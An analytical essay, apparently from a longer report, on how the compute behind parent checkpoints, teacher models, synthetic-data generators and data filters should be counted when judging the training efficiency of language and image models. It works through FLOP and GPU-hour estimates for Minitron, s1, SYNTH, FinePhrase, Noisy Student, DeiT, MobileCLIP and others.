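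Pruning easily beat training from scratch when the parent model's training tokens weren't counted. When they were, training from scratch beat both Minitron methods, while sparse pruning kept a small lead. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra training can match the benefit of structured pruning but not that of the finest-grained sparse pruning. Their results don't fully support this, since Sheared LLaMA and FLAP are structured methods and also stayed slightly ahead.

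The comparison also favours structured pruning because it matches tokens rather than compute. The parent had 8 billion parameters, so each of its 200 billion tokens took nearly twice as much compute as a token for the smaller model. By the usual formula, training the parent, pruning it and retraining the result took about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, against 6.8 × 10²¹ for training the smaller model from scratch on 250 billion tokens. The same compute could have trained the smaller model from scratch on about 400 billion tokens. However, the pruned models might have done better with distillation, which Minitron relies on but the team didn't use in retraining.

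### Recent pruned models

Pruning another developer's checkpoint can add a training stage. Nvidia later made a 4-billion-parameter Minitron from Llama 3.1 8B without access to Meta's original training data, as *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes. Nvidia therefore first trained the parent on the data it planned to use for distillation. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, puts this "teacher correction" at about 100 billion tokens, on top of 94 billion for the distillation. Because the parent is larger than the student, correcting it took roughly 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost twice the compute for training the student.

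*TraceNAS* (2026) describes a new way to choose which parts of a model to remove, and uses it to cut Llama 2 7B to 2.7 billion parameters. Its results list the tokens for the search and the retraining, but not the 2 trillion that Meta used for the parent. The table below compares final-run compute with the pretraining of the starting checkpoint, using the six-operation rule for both:

| Model | Tokens in final run | Final-run compute (FLOP) | Checkpoint's pretraining (FLOP) | Ratio |
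|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | 23.5 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 770,000 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | At most 79 billion | At most 1.5 × 10²² | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | At least 230 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 94 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 280 |
| Minitron 8B | 94 billion | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 7.5 × 10²³ | 160 |
| TraceNAS 2.7B | 50 billion | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 8.0 × 10²² | 100 |

### Counting a family of models

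Adding the checkpoint's compute to every model's total creates a different problem, because it counts the same training more than once. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, then releases 20 updates, each of which continues from the last with another 10²² FLOP. Counting only the final run gives the twentieth update 10²² FLOP, although 1.2 × 10²⁴ went into it. But if each of the 21 releases is counted with its full history, their totals add up to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 19 times what the developer actually used. The same happens on a smaller scale with the Minitron family, where counting the parent's compute in full for all three models triples the family's total.

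Choosing a total that fits the question avoids both errors. The compute a company or industry used is the sum of all its training runs, each counted once. The compute one model depends on is the sum of its ancestors' compute, and these sums should not be added together across models.

Each training run should also count only once within a single model's history. Nemotron-4 15B supplied Minitron 4B's weights, by way of the 8-billion-parameter model, and also served as its teacher, so adding the checkpoint's compute to the teacher's would count the same run twice. Amortising a run's compute over the models that use it also avoids double counting, but each model's share changes as more models are added. If DeepSeek distilled R1 into a seventh model, the share of R1's compute assigned to each of the first six would fall slightly.

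It is also hard to decide how far back to count. Alibaba used its earlier Qwen2 models to filter Qwen2.5's pretraining data, and used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to generate some of it. If the 72-billion-parameter model trained on all 7 trillion tokens of the Qwen2 data, its training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as pretraining Qwen2.5-32B. A full count for s1-32B would include that compute and whatever went into producing Qwen2's own data.

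### Comparing methods that reuse old work

In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers should routinely build on earlier programs instead of starting again. In one experiment, they trained an existing Atari-playing program for 20 million more frames, and it matched one trained from scratch for 400 million. That is a 20-fold saving, but the existing program had already trained for 200 million frames, and counting those reduces the saving to 1.8-fold. Researchers who only want to know which method is better can avoid much of this accounting.

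Agarwal and colleagues advise that methods building on earlier work be compared using exactly the same work and procedure, and that the checkpoints and data be published so that others can make the same comparison. A starting checkpoint's score doesn't fully determine the results. When they used two teachers that played about equally well but had different training histories, the students turned out differently. The ranking of the training methods stayed the same, though, which suggests that rankings carry over to new starting points better than the size of a saving does. Rankings may not carry over to training from scratch, since the DrQ method beat Rainbow when both started from nothing with little data, but lost when both learned from an existing program.

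*TraceNAS* mostly follows this advice, because its model and Sheared LLaMA both start from Llama 2 7B. The TraceNAS model averaged 62.8% on eight tests after 20 billion tokens of retraining, while Sheared LLaMA averaged 62.6% after 50 billion. Leaving out Llama 2 7B's pretraining compute is fair here, since it is the same for both. But TraceNAS retrained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web collection that didn't exist when Sheared LLaMA came out, so better data may explain part of the gain.

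The s1 team's claim to have the most sample-efficient open reasoning model is harder to judge, because the competing models had different teachers as well as more examples. A closer comparison is between the version of s1 trained on R1's answers and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had the same teacher and 800 times as many examples. Their scores are nearly equal on the competition problems in MATH500 (94.4% for s1 and 94.3% for DeepSeek's model) and close on graduate-level science questions (60.6% and 62.1%). On AIME 2024, s1 scored 56.7%, but Muennighoff and colleagues give DeepSeek's model 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in another, so the extra examples made either a large difference or almost none. DeepSeek also started from the plain Qwen2.5-32B checkpoint, while s1 started from the Instruct version, which Alibaba had already trained on its million or so examples.

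## Does model-written or model-filtered data carry a compute cost?

DeepSeek used very little compute to generate the training examples for R1's six student models, compared with the compute used to pretrain those students. But models now also write much of the text used in pretraining, and generating that text can take more compute than training on it.

A model can write new text, rephrase existing text, or score web pages so that the developer keeps only the best. Reading or writing a token takes a third as many operations per parameter as training on it, so which costs more depends mainly on the helper model's size relative to the student's:

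| What the helper does | Operations per token of training data | Exceeds one training pass if the helper is |
|---|---|---|
| Writes from a short prompt | 2 × helper's parameters | More than 3 times the student's size |
| Rephrases a text of similar length | 4 × helper's parameters | More than 1.5 times the student's size |
| Scores pages and keeps a tenth of them | 20 × helper's parameters | More than 0.3 times the student's size |

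If the student goes through the data four times instead of once, the helper can be four times as large before its work takes more compute than the student's training. These figures exclude the compute used to train the helper.

### Text written by a model

Microsoft's phi-1, a small programming model from 2023, was an early success for synthetic data. It learned from textbooks and exercises that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote, and from web code that a classifier picked out after GPT-4 had graded a sample. Its successor, phi-1.5, had 1.3 billion parameters and trained mostly on synthetic textbooks. According to *It's All Training*, phi-1.5 matched the scores of much larger models.

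OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3.5's size. If it had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, generating each token took about 45 times as much compute as training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it once. Training GPT-3 itself took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train the smaller model on about 40 trillion tokens. Counting only the smaller model's training leaves out nearly all of this compute.

*It's All Training*, which the company PleIAs and several universities published in September 2026, gives a much fuller account of the compute used to produce the SYNTH corpus. Pretraining the 594-million-parameter model took 843 GPU-hours, while producing the corpus took 6,145, over seven times as many. The team divides the corpus hours equally among the four models it trained on SYNTH, which adds 1,536 GPU-hours to each and brings the 594-million-parameter model's total to 2,379.

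For comparison, the team trained a model of the same design for the same number of steps on English Wikipedia. That took about 945 GPU-hours, including a short extra stage to teach it the format of the tests. The SYNTH model's relative cost depends heavily on how the corpus is counted:

| What the SYNTH model's total includes | GPU-hours | Relative to the Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 843 | 0.9× |
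| An equal quarter of the corpus | 2,379 | 2.5× |
| A share of the corpus in proportion to each model's training compute | About 3,460 | 3.7× |
| The whole corpus | 6,988 | 7.4× |

The first row shows a small saving only because the chips ran faster in one run. Both runs performed about the same number of operations. The figures in the second and third rows will fall if more developers train on SYNTH, which is public.

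These figures leave out the frontier model that taught the helpers, which an appendix identifies as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team called it 81,264 times and received 133.2 million tokens of output. Running Gemini probably added little compute. Even if it used a trillion parameters per token, generating that output would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 6% of the paper's estimate of 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for producing the corpus.

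Training the models used to make the corpus took far more compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, wrote the arithmetic exercises. If it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the figure the paper gives for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3,000 times as much as the SYNTH model's final run.

### What did the extra compute buy?

The SYNTH model scored much higher than the Wikipedia model, so the two aren't being compared at a fixed score. The SYNTH model scored 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests and 24.3% on eight open-ended ones, while the Wikipedia model scored 26.1% and 10.2%. A third model, trained on educational PDFs, scored 25.1% and 13.5%. The SYNTH model led the other two by 11 to 17 points.

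Nobody knows how much more training the Wikipedia model would need to catch up. It had already trained on its 9 billion tokens about 17 times, and its multiple-choice score was still close to chance, so more passes might not be enough.

Comparing the SYNTH model with Qwen3-0.6B is closer to a fixed-score comparison, since the SYNTH model almost matches it on the open-ended tests, though it trails by 4.7 points on the multiple-choice ones. Pretraining Qwen3-0.6B on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 230 times the compute of the SYNTH model's final run. Adding the compute for the whole corpus to the SYNTH model's total cuts that advantage to about 26-fold. Adding the compute used to train Qwen3-8B as well makes the SYNTH model's total larger than Qwen3-0.6B's.

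Both comparisons depend on the choice of tests. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens from each of several collections and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on SYNTH gave an average score of 10.0, compared with 11.8 for high-scoring pages from FineWeb, a large web collection, and 13.8 for DCLM, another filtered web collection.

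The PleIAs team tested its models in SYNTH's format of questions, reasoning and answers, while Niklaus and colleagues had models complete texts after three examples, which may suit web-trained models better. The training runs by Niklaus and colleagues were also much shorter.

SYNTH's narrow coverage also matters. The largest PleIAs model declined to answer about 20% of the time when asked about topics in SYNTH's source articles, and 67% of the time for other Wikipedia topics. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims were correct on the source topics, compared with 62% on the others. A web-trained model with the same number of active parameters declined only 7% of the time on the other topics, and 81% of its checkable claims there were correct.

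### Text rephrased by a model

A rephrasing model can be fairly small because the source text already contains the facts. Niklaus and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 models turn web pages into mathematical word problems with solutions, then trained 1.2-billion-parameter students on a mixture of this text and ordinary web pages. Students scored 15.3 when the 1-billion-parameter Gemma generated the problems and 14.8 when the 27-billion-parameter one did. The larger generator used 27 times as much compute per token without improving the score, so the compute spent on data can be a poor measure of its value.

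The team then used SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to produce FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion rephrased tokens. At four operations per parameter per token, this took about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than the estimate for SYNTH even though FinePhrase has six times as many tokens. Training SmolLM2 took much more compute, about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, used FinePhrase to work out how much of a compute budget should go to rewriting. Their formula counts the work of rewriting in full:

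total = 6 × N × D + 4 × Nᵣ × R × D

N is the student's parameters, D its training tokens, Nᵣ the rewriter's parameters and R the share of the training tokens that are rewrites. The first term is the compute for training the student. The second is the compute for reading the original documents and writing the new versions, with each rewrite assumed to be as long as its original. The formula assigns all the rewriting compute to one student and omits the compute for training the rewriter.

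At a budget of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the best share of rewrites for predicting general text was under 10%. At 10²² FLOP it was 32%, because rewriting takes a smaller fraction of the budget when the student is larger. Rewriting took less than 2% of the budget for the 22-billion-parameter student.

That student predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute. But SmolLM2 had written a third of the student's data. Including SmolLM2's training would raise the student's total from 10²² to about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the student would no longer appear to have used less compute.

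### Does the generator add knowledge?

The case for counting a rephraser's training is stronger if the student learns things from the rephraser that aren't in the source text. Roberts and colleagues found signs of this in mathematics and code, where the best share of rewrites in the training data reached 100%. They suggest that SmolLM2, the rephraser, had learned from better mathematics and code than their web pages contained. If so, its rewrites would pass on some of what it had learned.

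Other results suggest that rearranging text helps even when the generator has no outside knowledge. Roberts and colleagues also trained rewriters on the same 5 billion tokens the rewriters would later rewrite. Models trained with these rewrites beat the best models trained on the original text alone, at every size up to 3 billion parameters. A full count is easier here because each rewriter was the same size as its student and had less training, so including the rewriter would less than double the total.

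*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* gives similar evidence for SynPro, a method that trains a generator to rephrase and reformat a limited supply of text. The generator normally starts from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, an open model. When the researchers started it from their own 400-million-parameter model instead, SynPro kept about 86% of its gain over repeating the text. They still used outside models to judge the generator's output, so the method still depended on some upstream compute.

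### Saving text and saving compute

Making the data took only 19–27% of SynPro's GPU-hours, partly because the models trained on it many times. For a single pass over the equivalent of the original text, SynPro took 5.0 times as many GPU-hours as plain repetition for the 400-million-parameter model and 2.6 times as many for the 1.1-billion-parameter one.

The researchers also estimated how much fresh text would give the same scores. For the 400-million-parameter model, which trained on 48.0 billion tokens, the estimate was 34.1 billion fresh tokens. At the same training speed, training on that much fresh text would have taken about 115 GPU-hours, compared with 221 for SynPro. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, the figures are about 500 and 614. SynPro therefore needs less fresh text, which a developer may not have, but uses more compute to reach the same scores than training on fresh text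 would.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) explicitly trades compute for data by treating compute as unlimited. The paper used Llama 3.1 8B to rephrase each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times to train a 300-million-parameter student. Matching the student's performance without synthetic data would take an estimated 1.48 times as much real text. With a method that inserts written explanations into the documents, the estimate rises to 1.80 times. These savings are in data only, and generating each rephrased token took nearly nine times as much compute as training the student on it once.

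A "compute-matched" comparison can leave out the compute used to produce model-written data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, use the term for models trained on equal numbers of tokens. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write new documents related to existing ones, then trained another model of that size on both the existing and new documents. With 200 billion training tokens, this gave 42% of the accuracy gain that 20 times as much real text would have given.

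But 75 billion of those tokens were synthetic. If each source document was about as long as the synthetic one written from it, generating them took roughly 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a quarter of the compute for the training run. The generator also started from a model pretrained on the same documents. If that model had a full training run, the method used more than twice as much compute in total as the supposedly matched baseline. The baseline had stopped improving, so extra compute might not have helped it much.

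*BeyondWeb*, a 2025 paper from DatologyAI, reports "up to 7.7x faster training" than with open web data. If that figure excludes data preparation, and a model the size of the student had rephrased every token, counting the rephrasing would reduce it to about 4.6x. The reduction would be larger with a larger rephraser, and smaller if some of the training data were ordinary web text.

### When leaving out data preparation is harmless

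Some synthetic data comes from a mathematical formula, so there is no generator to train. Biswas and El Karoui (2026), in *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models*, trained forecasting models on random curves drawn from Gaussian processes, for which the formula gives the exact probability of every possible future. They used these probabilities as the training target instead of the single randomly drawn future used in ordinary training. Their models reached the same error with 38–46% fewer operations.

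Those savings count only training compute. They leave out calculating the probabilities, which the researchers do when they make the data, storing the results. Including that step should barely change the savings. Drawing a curve of 512 points already takes roughly 45 million operations, mostly to factorise a matrix, and the same factorisation gives the probabilities with little extra computation. Training on that curve takes about 390 million operations for their smallest model and 240 billion for their largest. Both methods also need the same curves, so the compute used to draw them cancels out.

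### Text filtered by a model

The compute used for filtering is easy to overlook because the text that remains may be entirely human-written. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, relies on scores from 0 to 5 that originally came from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Having a model that large read a trillion tokens would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers avoid this by having the large model grade a sample, then training a small classifier to imitate its grades. Grading a million pages of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a classifier with 100 million parameters could then read a trillion tokens using 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

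The benefit of filtering can be large. Niklaus and colleagues trained identical models on equal amounts of high-scoring and low-scoring web text. The model trained on high-scoring text averaged 11.8, and the other averaged 8.8. Both final runs took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so final-run compute alone doesn't explain the difference. When many developers use the same filtered collection, each one's share of the filtering compute can be very small, but a small team that filters for one model may use as much compute on filtering as on training.

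Small scorers add little compute. In the SynPro experiments, two methods that select which text to repeat added 7–11% to the GPU-hours per pass for the 400-million-parameter model and 3–6% for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. Both methods gave little or no improvement over repeating all the text.

Judging becomes much more expensive when a large model reasons at length about each item. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports the cost of two synthetic datasets for post-training, the stage that follows pretraining:

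| Dataset | Writing | Judging | Pairs judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | $15.56 | $1,052.67 | 105,882 |
| Summarisation | $12.64 | $2,111.78 | 110,448 |

The judge was Qwen3-32B, and the paper prices the writing at the rate for Llama 3.1 8B. If the writing model had 8 billion parameters, then based on the token counts, judging took about 31 times as many operations as writing for the first dataset and 87 times as many for the second. Counting only the writing model would leave out nearly all of the compute.

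### Data made by people

Training on more human text raises final-run compute. For a 594-million-parameter model, another billion tokens adds 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, whether the text was free or took experts years to write. Replacing weak text with the same amount of better text raises the score without adding compute, so a fixed-score comparison records the improvement as algorithmic progress. The same problem arises with large collections of images labelled by people.

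Most of SYNTH's source articles come from a list of about 50,000 that Wikipedia's volunteers consider especially important. The volunteers' work in writing and selecting articles helped both the SYNTH model and the Wikipedia model, but it counts as zero GPU-hours for each in the comparison.

Human and machine work could both be measured in dollars, but prices change quickly and may leave out some costs. *Human or Synthetic?* had to cite an archived price list because the provider had removed the models the paper used. Those models were also free to download, so the provider's prices probably cover running them but not the largest upstream cost, which is what Meta and Alibaba spent on training them.

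### Web text that already contains model output

A developer who doesn't deliberately use synthetic data may still collect some from the web. Roberts and colleagues kept only documents from web archives dated before 2023 to reduce the amount of model-written text in their natural data. Otherwise, their "no rewrites" models would have trained on an unknown amount of model-written text, making it harder to measure what the rewrites added.

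The compute behind such text could be substantial. Suppose a billion-parameter model trains on a trillion tokens from the web, a tenth of which were generated by a model using 100 billion parameters per token. Training takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, while generating that tenth took 2 × 10²² FLOP. The developer of the smaller model didn't pay for that generation, and the people who generated the text had their own uses for it. Counting all of that compute toward one later model would be hard to justify, and tracing it through every earlier model would be impossible in practice.

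The effect of model-written text on scores is also hard to isolate, since newer web archives differ from older ones in many other ways. The best available evidence comes from experiments that add a known amount of it. In the largest runs by Roberts and colleagues, average prediction error fell from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte when rewrites made up 32% of the training data. Error on code fell from 1.106 to 0.694, while error on ordinary English web text hardly changed (0.827 and 0.828).

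Those were deliberate rewrites of educational pages into tutorials, tables and similar formats, so they are probably more useful than the average machine-written page. Still, they show that model-written text can greatly improve some abilities while leaving others almost unchanged. If model output that ends up in web data by accident has a similar effect, some of the apparent efficiency gains in models trained on recent web data could come from earlier models, even when the new models' developers never used a teacher.

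## How does upstream compute affect efficiency claims in image recognition?

By 2019, the best scores on ImageNet depended on much more than its 1.28 million training photographs. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) compared networks by "top-1" accuracy, the share of images a network labels correctly on its first guess. No network trained on ImageNet alone scored above 85.5%. The three that scored higher had also used between 300 million and 3.5 billion other images.

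### Pretraining on larger collections

Two common sources of extra images were ImageNet-21k, a public collection of about 14 million images, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million. Google's Vision Transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, benefited greatly from this extra data. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) reports that a ViT with 86 million parameters scored 77.9% after training on ImageNet alone and 84.15% after pretraining on JFT-300M.

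ViT's developers did report the compute for pretraining. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) gives it in core-days, the number of processor cores multiplied by the days they ran:

| Model | Extra images | Core-days |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 230 |
| ViT-L/16 | JFT-300M | 680 |
| ViT-H/14 | JFT-300M | 2,500 |
| BiT-L | JFT-300M | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student | JFT-300M, without its labels | 12,300 |

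The figures leave out whatever work went into JFT's labels, which the ViT models and BiT-L used. The figure for Noisy Student also leaves out most of its training.

### Noisy Student

Xie and colleagues used JFT's images but replaced its labels with ones from a teacher model, EfficientNet-B7, which they had trained on ImageNet. They then trained a larger student network, EfficientNet-L2, on both sets of images. During training, they distorted the student's images and randomly switched off parts of the network so that it had to do more than copy the teacher. They then used this student as the teacher for a new L2 network, and repeated the step once more. The three students scored 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%.

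The paper gives one training time, six days on 2,048 cores, for a run with 14 JFT images per ImageNet image. That is 12,288 core-days, the figure in the table. But the 88.4% model needed three runs, and the last used 28 JFT images per ImageNet image. If training time grows with the number of images processed, the three runs took about 48,000 core-days, four times the listed figure.

The first teacher, a B7, took only about 1% as much compute as the first L2 student, because an L2 network takes about five times as long to train as a B7 and the student processed 15 times as many images as its teacher. Labelling the images took less than 1% of a run's compute, since each teacher processed each image only once. The listed figure covers one run the size of the first, so nearly all the compute it leaves out went into the second and third L2 runs, which together raised the score by 0.8 points.

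Leaving out this compute makes later progress look smaller. ViT-H/14 scored 88.55%, slightly above Noisy Student, with about a fifth of the core-days listed for Noisy Student, or about a nineteenth of the fuller total. Fixed-score comparisons can therefore understate an efficiency gain if the older model has the larger uncounted cost. (ViT-H/14 did have JFT's labels, though, and Noisy Student used extra compute partly to do without them.)

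### DeiT

Touvron and colleagues wanted to train ViT without JFT. Their DeiT-B has the same 86 million parameters as the smaller ViT above, but they distorted the training images more heavily and made other changes to the procedure. It scored 81.8% after 53 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and 83.1% after another 20 hours of fine-tuning on larger versions of the images. It used no teacher or outside images, so none of its gain over ViT's 77.9% came from an upstream model.

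A second version learned from a teacher and scored 83.4% before the extra fine-tuning. The teacher was RegNetY-16GF, a network of similar size that Touvron and colleagues had trained on the same images and that scored 82.9%. They say it is 20% slower to train than DeiT-B, which implies about 64 hours. The teacher also had to process each distorted image while the student trained, which added about 21 hours if a forward pass takes a third as long as a training step. The total is then 138 hours, 2.6 times the 53 hours for the student alone.

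Using those 138 hours for ordinary training probably wouldn't have given the same result. Without a teacher, DeiT-B stopped improving after about 400 passes over ImageNet, or 71 hours. In the Apple team's language experiments, ordinary training did better than training with a teacher when the teacher's compute was counted in full, but that comparison assumed a large supply of fresh text. ImageNet has a fixed number of images, so a teacher can still improve a model after more passes over them stop helping.

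The benefit depended on the choice of teacher and the training target as well as the teacher's compute. A smaller RegNetY, which runs about three and a half times as fast, produced a student that scored 82.7%, compared with 83.1% for the larger teacher's student in the same test. Using another DeiT-B as the teacher gave 81.9%. A student that learned from the teacher's full probabilities, the usual method, scored 81.8%, no better than without a teacher. Learning from the teacher's single best answer instead gave 83.0%.

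### Dataset reinforcement

Running the teacher again for every new student takes a lot of compute. In *Reinforce Data, Multiply Impact*, Faghri, Pouransari and colleagues (2023) ran it once and stored its outputs with the dataset, a method they call dataset reinforcement. For each ImageNet photograph, they made 400 random variations by cropping, flipping, recolouring or erasing parts of it. They ran the teacher on each variation, then stored the teacher's ten highest probabilities and the settings needed to recreate the image. A student's training software picks one of these variations, recreates it and uses the stored probabilities as the target. Training ResNet-50, a common image network, takes about 1% longer this way.

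Making the reinforced dataset, ImageNet+, took 2,205 GPU-hours, while one standard ResNet-50 run of 300 passes took 206. ResNet-50 reached 79.6% after 150 passes over ImageNet+ and needed 1,000 passes over ordinary ImageNet to get the same score. At the same speed per pass, that is 103 GPU-hours instead of 687. Whether this is a saving depends on how many models share the cost of making the dataset:

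| Models sharing the cost | GPU-hours per model | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost not counted | 103 | 6.7 times less |
| 1 | 2,308 | 3.4 times more |
| 4 | 654 | About 5% less |
| 25 | 191 | 3.6 times less |

The team trained 25 network designs on ImageNet+, so the last row is a realistic way to share the upstream compute if the other designs gained as much as ResNet-50. A smaller version with 100 variations per image would have taken only 551 GPU-hours to make, and ResNet-50 scored 80.6% with either version after 300 passes.

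These totals exclude the teacher's training. The teacher was a group of four networks trained on Instagram images, so students trained only on ImageNet still benefited from a much larger collection. The totals also exclude the search for a good teacher. Faghri and colleagues tried 80 existing models and various combinations of them, each with three student designs. Training one ResNet-50 for 300 passes with each of the 80 would take about 16,500 GPU-hours, not counting running the teachers.

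### MobileCLIP

*MobileCLIP* (Vasu, Pouransari and colleagues, 2023) applied dataset reinforcement to CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. These models can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels, by choosing the category description that best fits each photograph. The Apple team wanted models small enough to run on phones. They started with 1.28 billion captioned images from the web, used a captioning model to write five new captions for each, and stored the outputs of two large CLIP models for the images and captions.

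The paper claims that this makes learning 10 to 1,000 times more efficient, but the range mixes two measures. The tenfold figure is for training steps, since models reached the same ImageNet accuracy in a tenth as many. The thousandfold figure is for the number of different images needed to reach the same score on Flickr30k, a test of matching photographs with captions. Every run in the Flickr30k experiment had the same number of steps, so the thousandfold gain saved no training compute.

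Neither figure includes the compute for making the dataset. Vasu and colleagues call this a one-time cost that many models share, and don't give a total. Their timings allow a rough estimate for the smaller, 12.8-million-image version of the dataset. On a machine with eight A100 chips, one pass takes:

- 1.3 hours with the captions and teacher outputs stored, the same as ordinary training;
- 4.1 hours with only the captions stored;
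- 21.1 hours with nothing stored.

Writing one caption per image would take about 17 hours, and running the teachers on one variation of each image would take about 2.8. The dataset has five new captions and 30 variations of each image, so making it would take roughly 170 hours. The paper's example of a model that reaches 61.7% on ImageNet after about a day of training therefore leaves out about a week of compute on the same machine. By the same method, making the 1.28-billion-image version took about nine times as long as training MobileCLIP-B, the largest model in the family, on it. Both estimates may be too high if writing captions in bulk is faster.

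Training the captioner and the two teachers also took compute. Their image networks each have about three and a half times as many parameters as MobileCLIP-B's and trained on a similar number of images, so each model probably took several times as much compute to train as MobileCLIP-B.

### Practice in 2025

Noisy Student and DeiT are now several years old, but newer models still depend on teachers, and developers still tend to measure efficiency by what the student processes. Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileCLIP2*, describe an updated version of MobileCLIP with better teachers, a new captioner and a web collection called DFN, which a filtering model had selected. They tested the main inputs separately by training the same model for the same number of steps on 12.8 million images. These are its ImageNet scores:

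| Added to the dataset | Original collection (DataComp) | DFN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6% | 49.9% |
| Model-written captions | 51.9% | 54.9% |
| Teacher outputs | 56.3% | 59.5% |
| Both | 61.6% | 63.0% |

The student's training compute is almost the same in every case, yet the score ranges from 44.6% to 63.0%. The inputs' benefits also overlap, so the improvement each one appears to cause depends on when it is added. Switching to DFN adds 5.3 points without captions or teachers, but only 1.4 with both.

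The MobileCLIP2 paper reports that training on its new reinforced data is up to five times as efficient as training on DataComp, and 1.3 to 1.7 times as efficient as training on the previous MobileCLIP data. These figures count only the images the student processes. To get the gain over the MobileCLIP data, the team pretrained a new captioner on 13 billion images, as many as each final MobileCLIP2 model trained on.

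Counting upstream training can reverse a comparison with other developers' models. MobileCLIP2-S4 scored 81.9% on ImageNet after training on 13 billion images (with repeats), while Google's SigLIP-SO400M scored 82.0% after 40 billion, so MobileCLIP2-S4 appears to need about a third as many. But its two teachers trained on 13 and 39 billion images and its captioner on 13 billion, for a total of 78 billion across the four models. SigLIP-SO400M uses more compute per image because it is about twice the size of MobileCLIP2-S4, but MobileCLIP2-S4 no longer has a clear advantage when the teachers and captioner are counted.

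### Dataset distillation

Dataset distillation is an extreme form of moving work into the data. It aims to replace a large training set with a tiny synthetic one that teaches a network nearly as much. In 2018, Tongzhou Wang and colleagues condensed MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits into ten artificial images. A network with the right starting weights could train on those ten images for a few steps and come close to its usual accuracy.

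Making the synthetic images takes far more compute than training on them. The software trains a network on the synthetic images, tests it on the real ones, adjusts the synthetic pixels to improve the result, and repeats this many times. Some later methods first train many networks on the full dataset, then adjust the synthetic images until training a new network on them changes its weights in a similar way.

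Suppose a team trains 100 networks for 50 passes over 50,000 real images, then uses the networks to make 100 synthetic images. The networks process 250 million images during training. Training a new network for 1,000 passes over the synthetic set processes only 100,000. Counting only this final run would leave out 99.96% of the work, even before including the adjustments to the synthetic pixels. The synthetic set could still save compute if thousands of later runs used it, for example to compare network designs.

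### How exposed are the two studies of progress?

The best-known estimate of progress in image recognition, a 44-fold fall in compute, is mostly unaffected by uncounted upstream compute. Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 networks, none of which used extra images or a teacher model: AlexNet, VGG-11, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet, DenseNet-121, five versions of ResNet, two MobileNets and three ShuffleNets.

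The main upstream input is the architecture search behind EfficientNet, which Hernandez and Brown didn't retrain. Without EfficientNet, the best network is ShuffleNet v2, with a 25-fold gain by 2018. The compute needed would then have halved about every 15 months, almost the same as the published 16. Their second ImageNet result depends more on the search, because the tenfold fall in the compute needed to match ResNet-50 comes entirely from EfficientNet.

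Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead of retraining networks. They collected the scores of about 100 models, estimated each model's training compute, and left out networks that came from architecture search. Applied strictly, that rule also removes Noisy Student, which uses EfficientNet. They then fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the year:

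accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Compute and images are measured relative to AlexNet's, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Because the two parts are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. The year terms represent algorithmic progress. One year raises C by 0.159, about as much as using 2.8 times more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the estimate on resampled data to measure its uncertainty, and concluded that better algorithms double effective compute every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

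Treating images as a separate input solves much of the problem of outside data. If a model trains on JFT-300M, the equation can attribute part of its higher score to the extra images instead of to better algorithms. For the improvement from ResNet-50 to BiT-L, it attributes 22% to data, 47% to compute and 31% to algorithms. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both trained on ImageNet alone, and the equation attributes 65% of the improvement between them to algorithms and the rest to compute. Epoch AI summarises the overall split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

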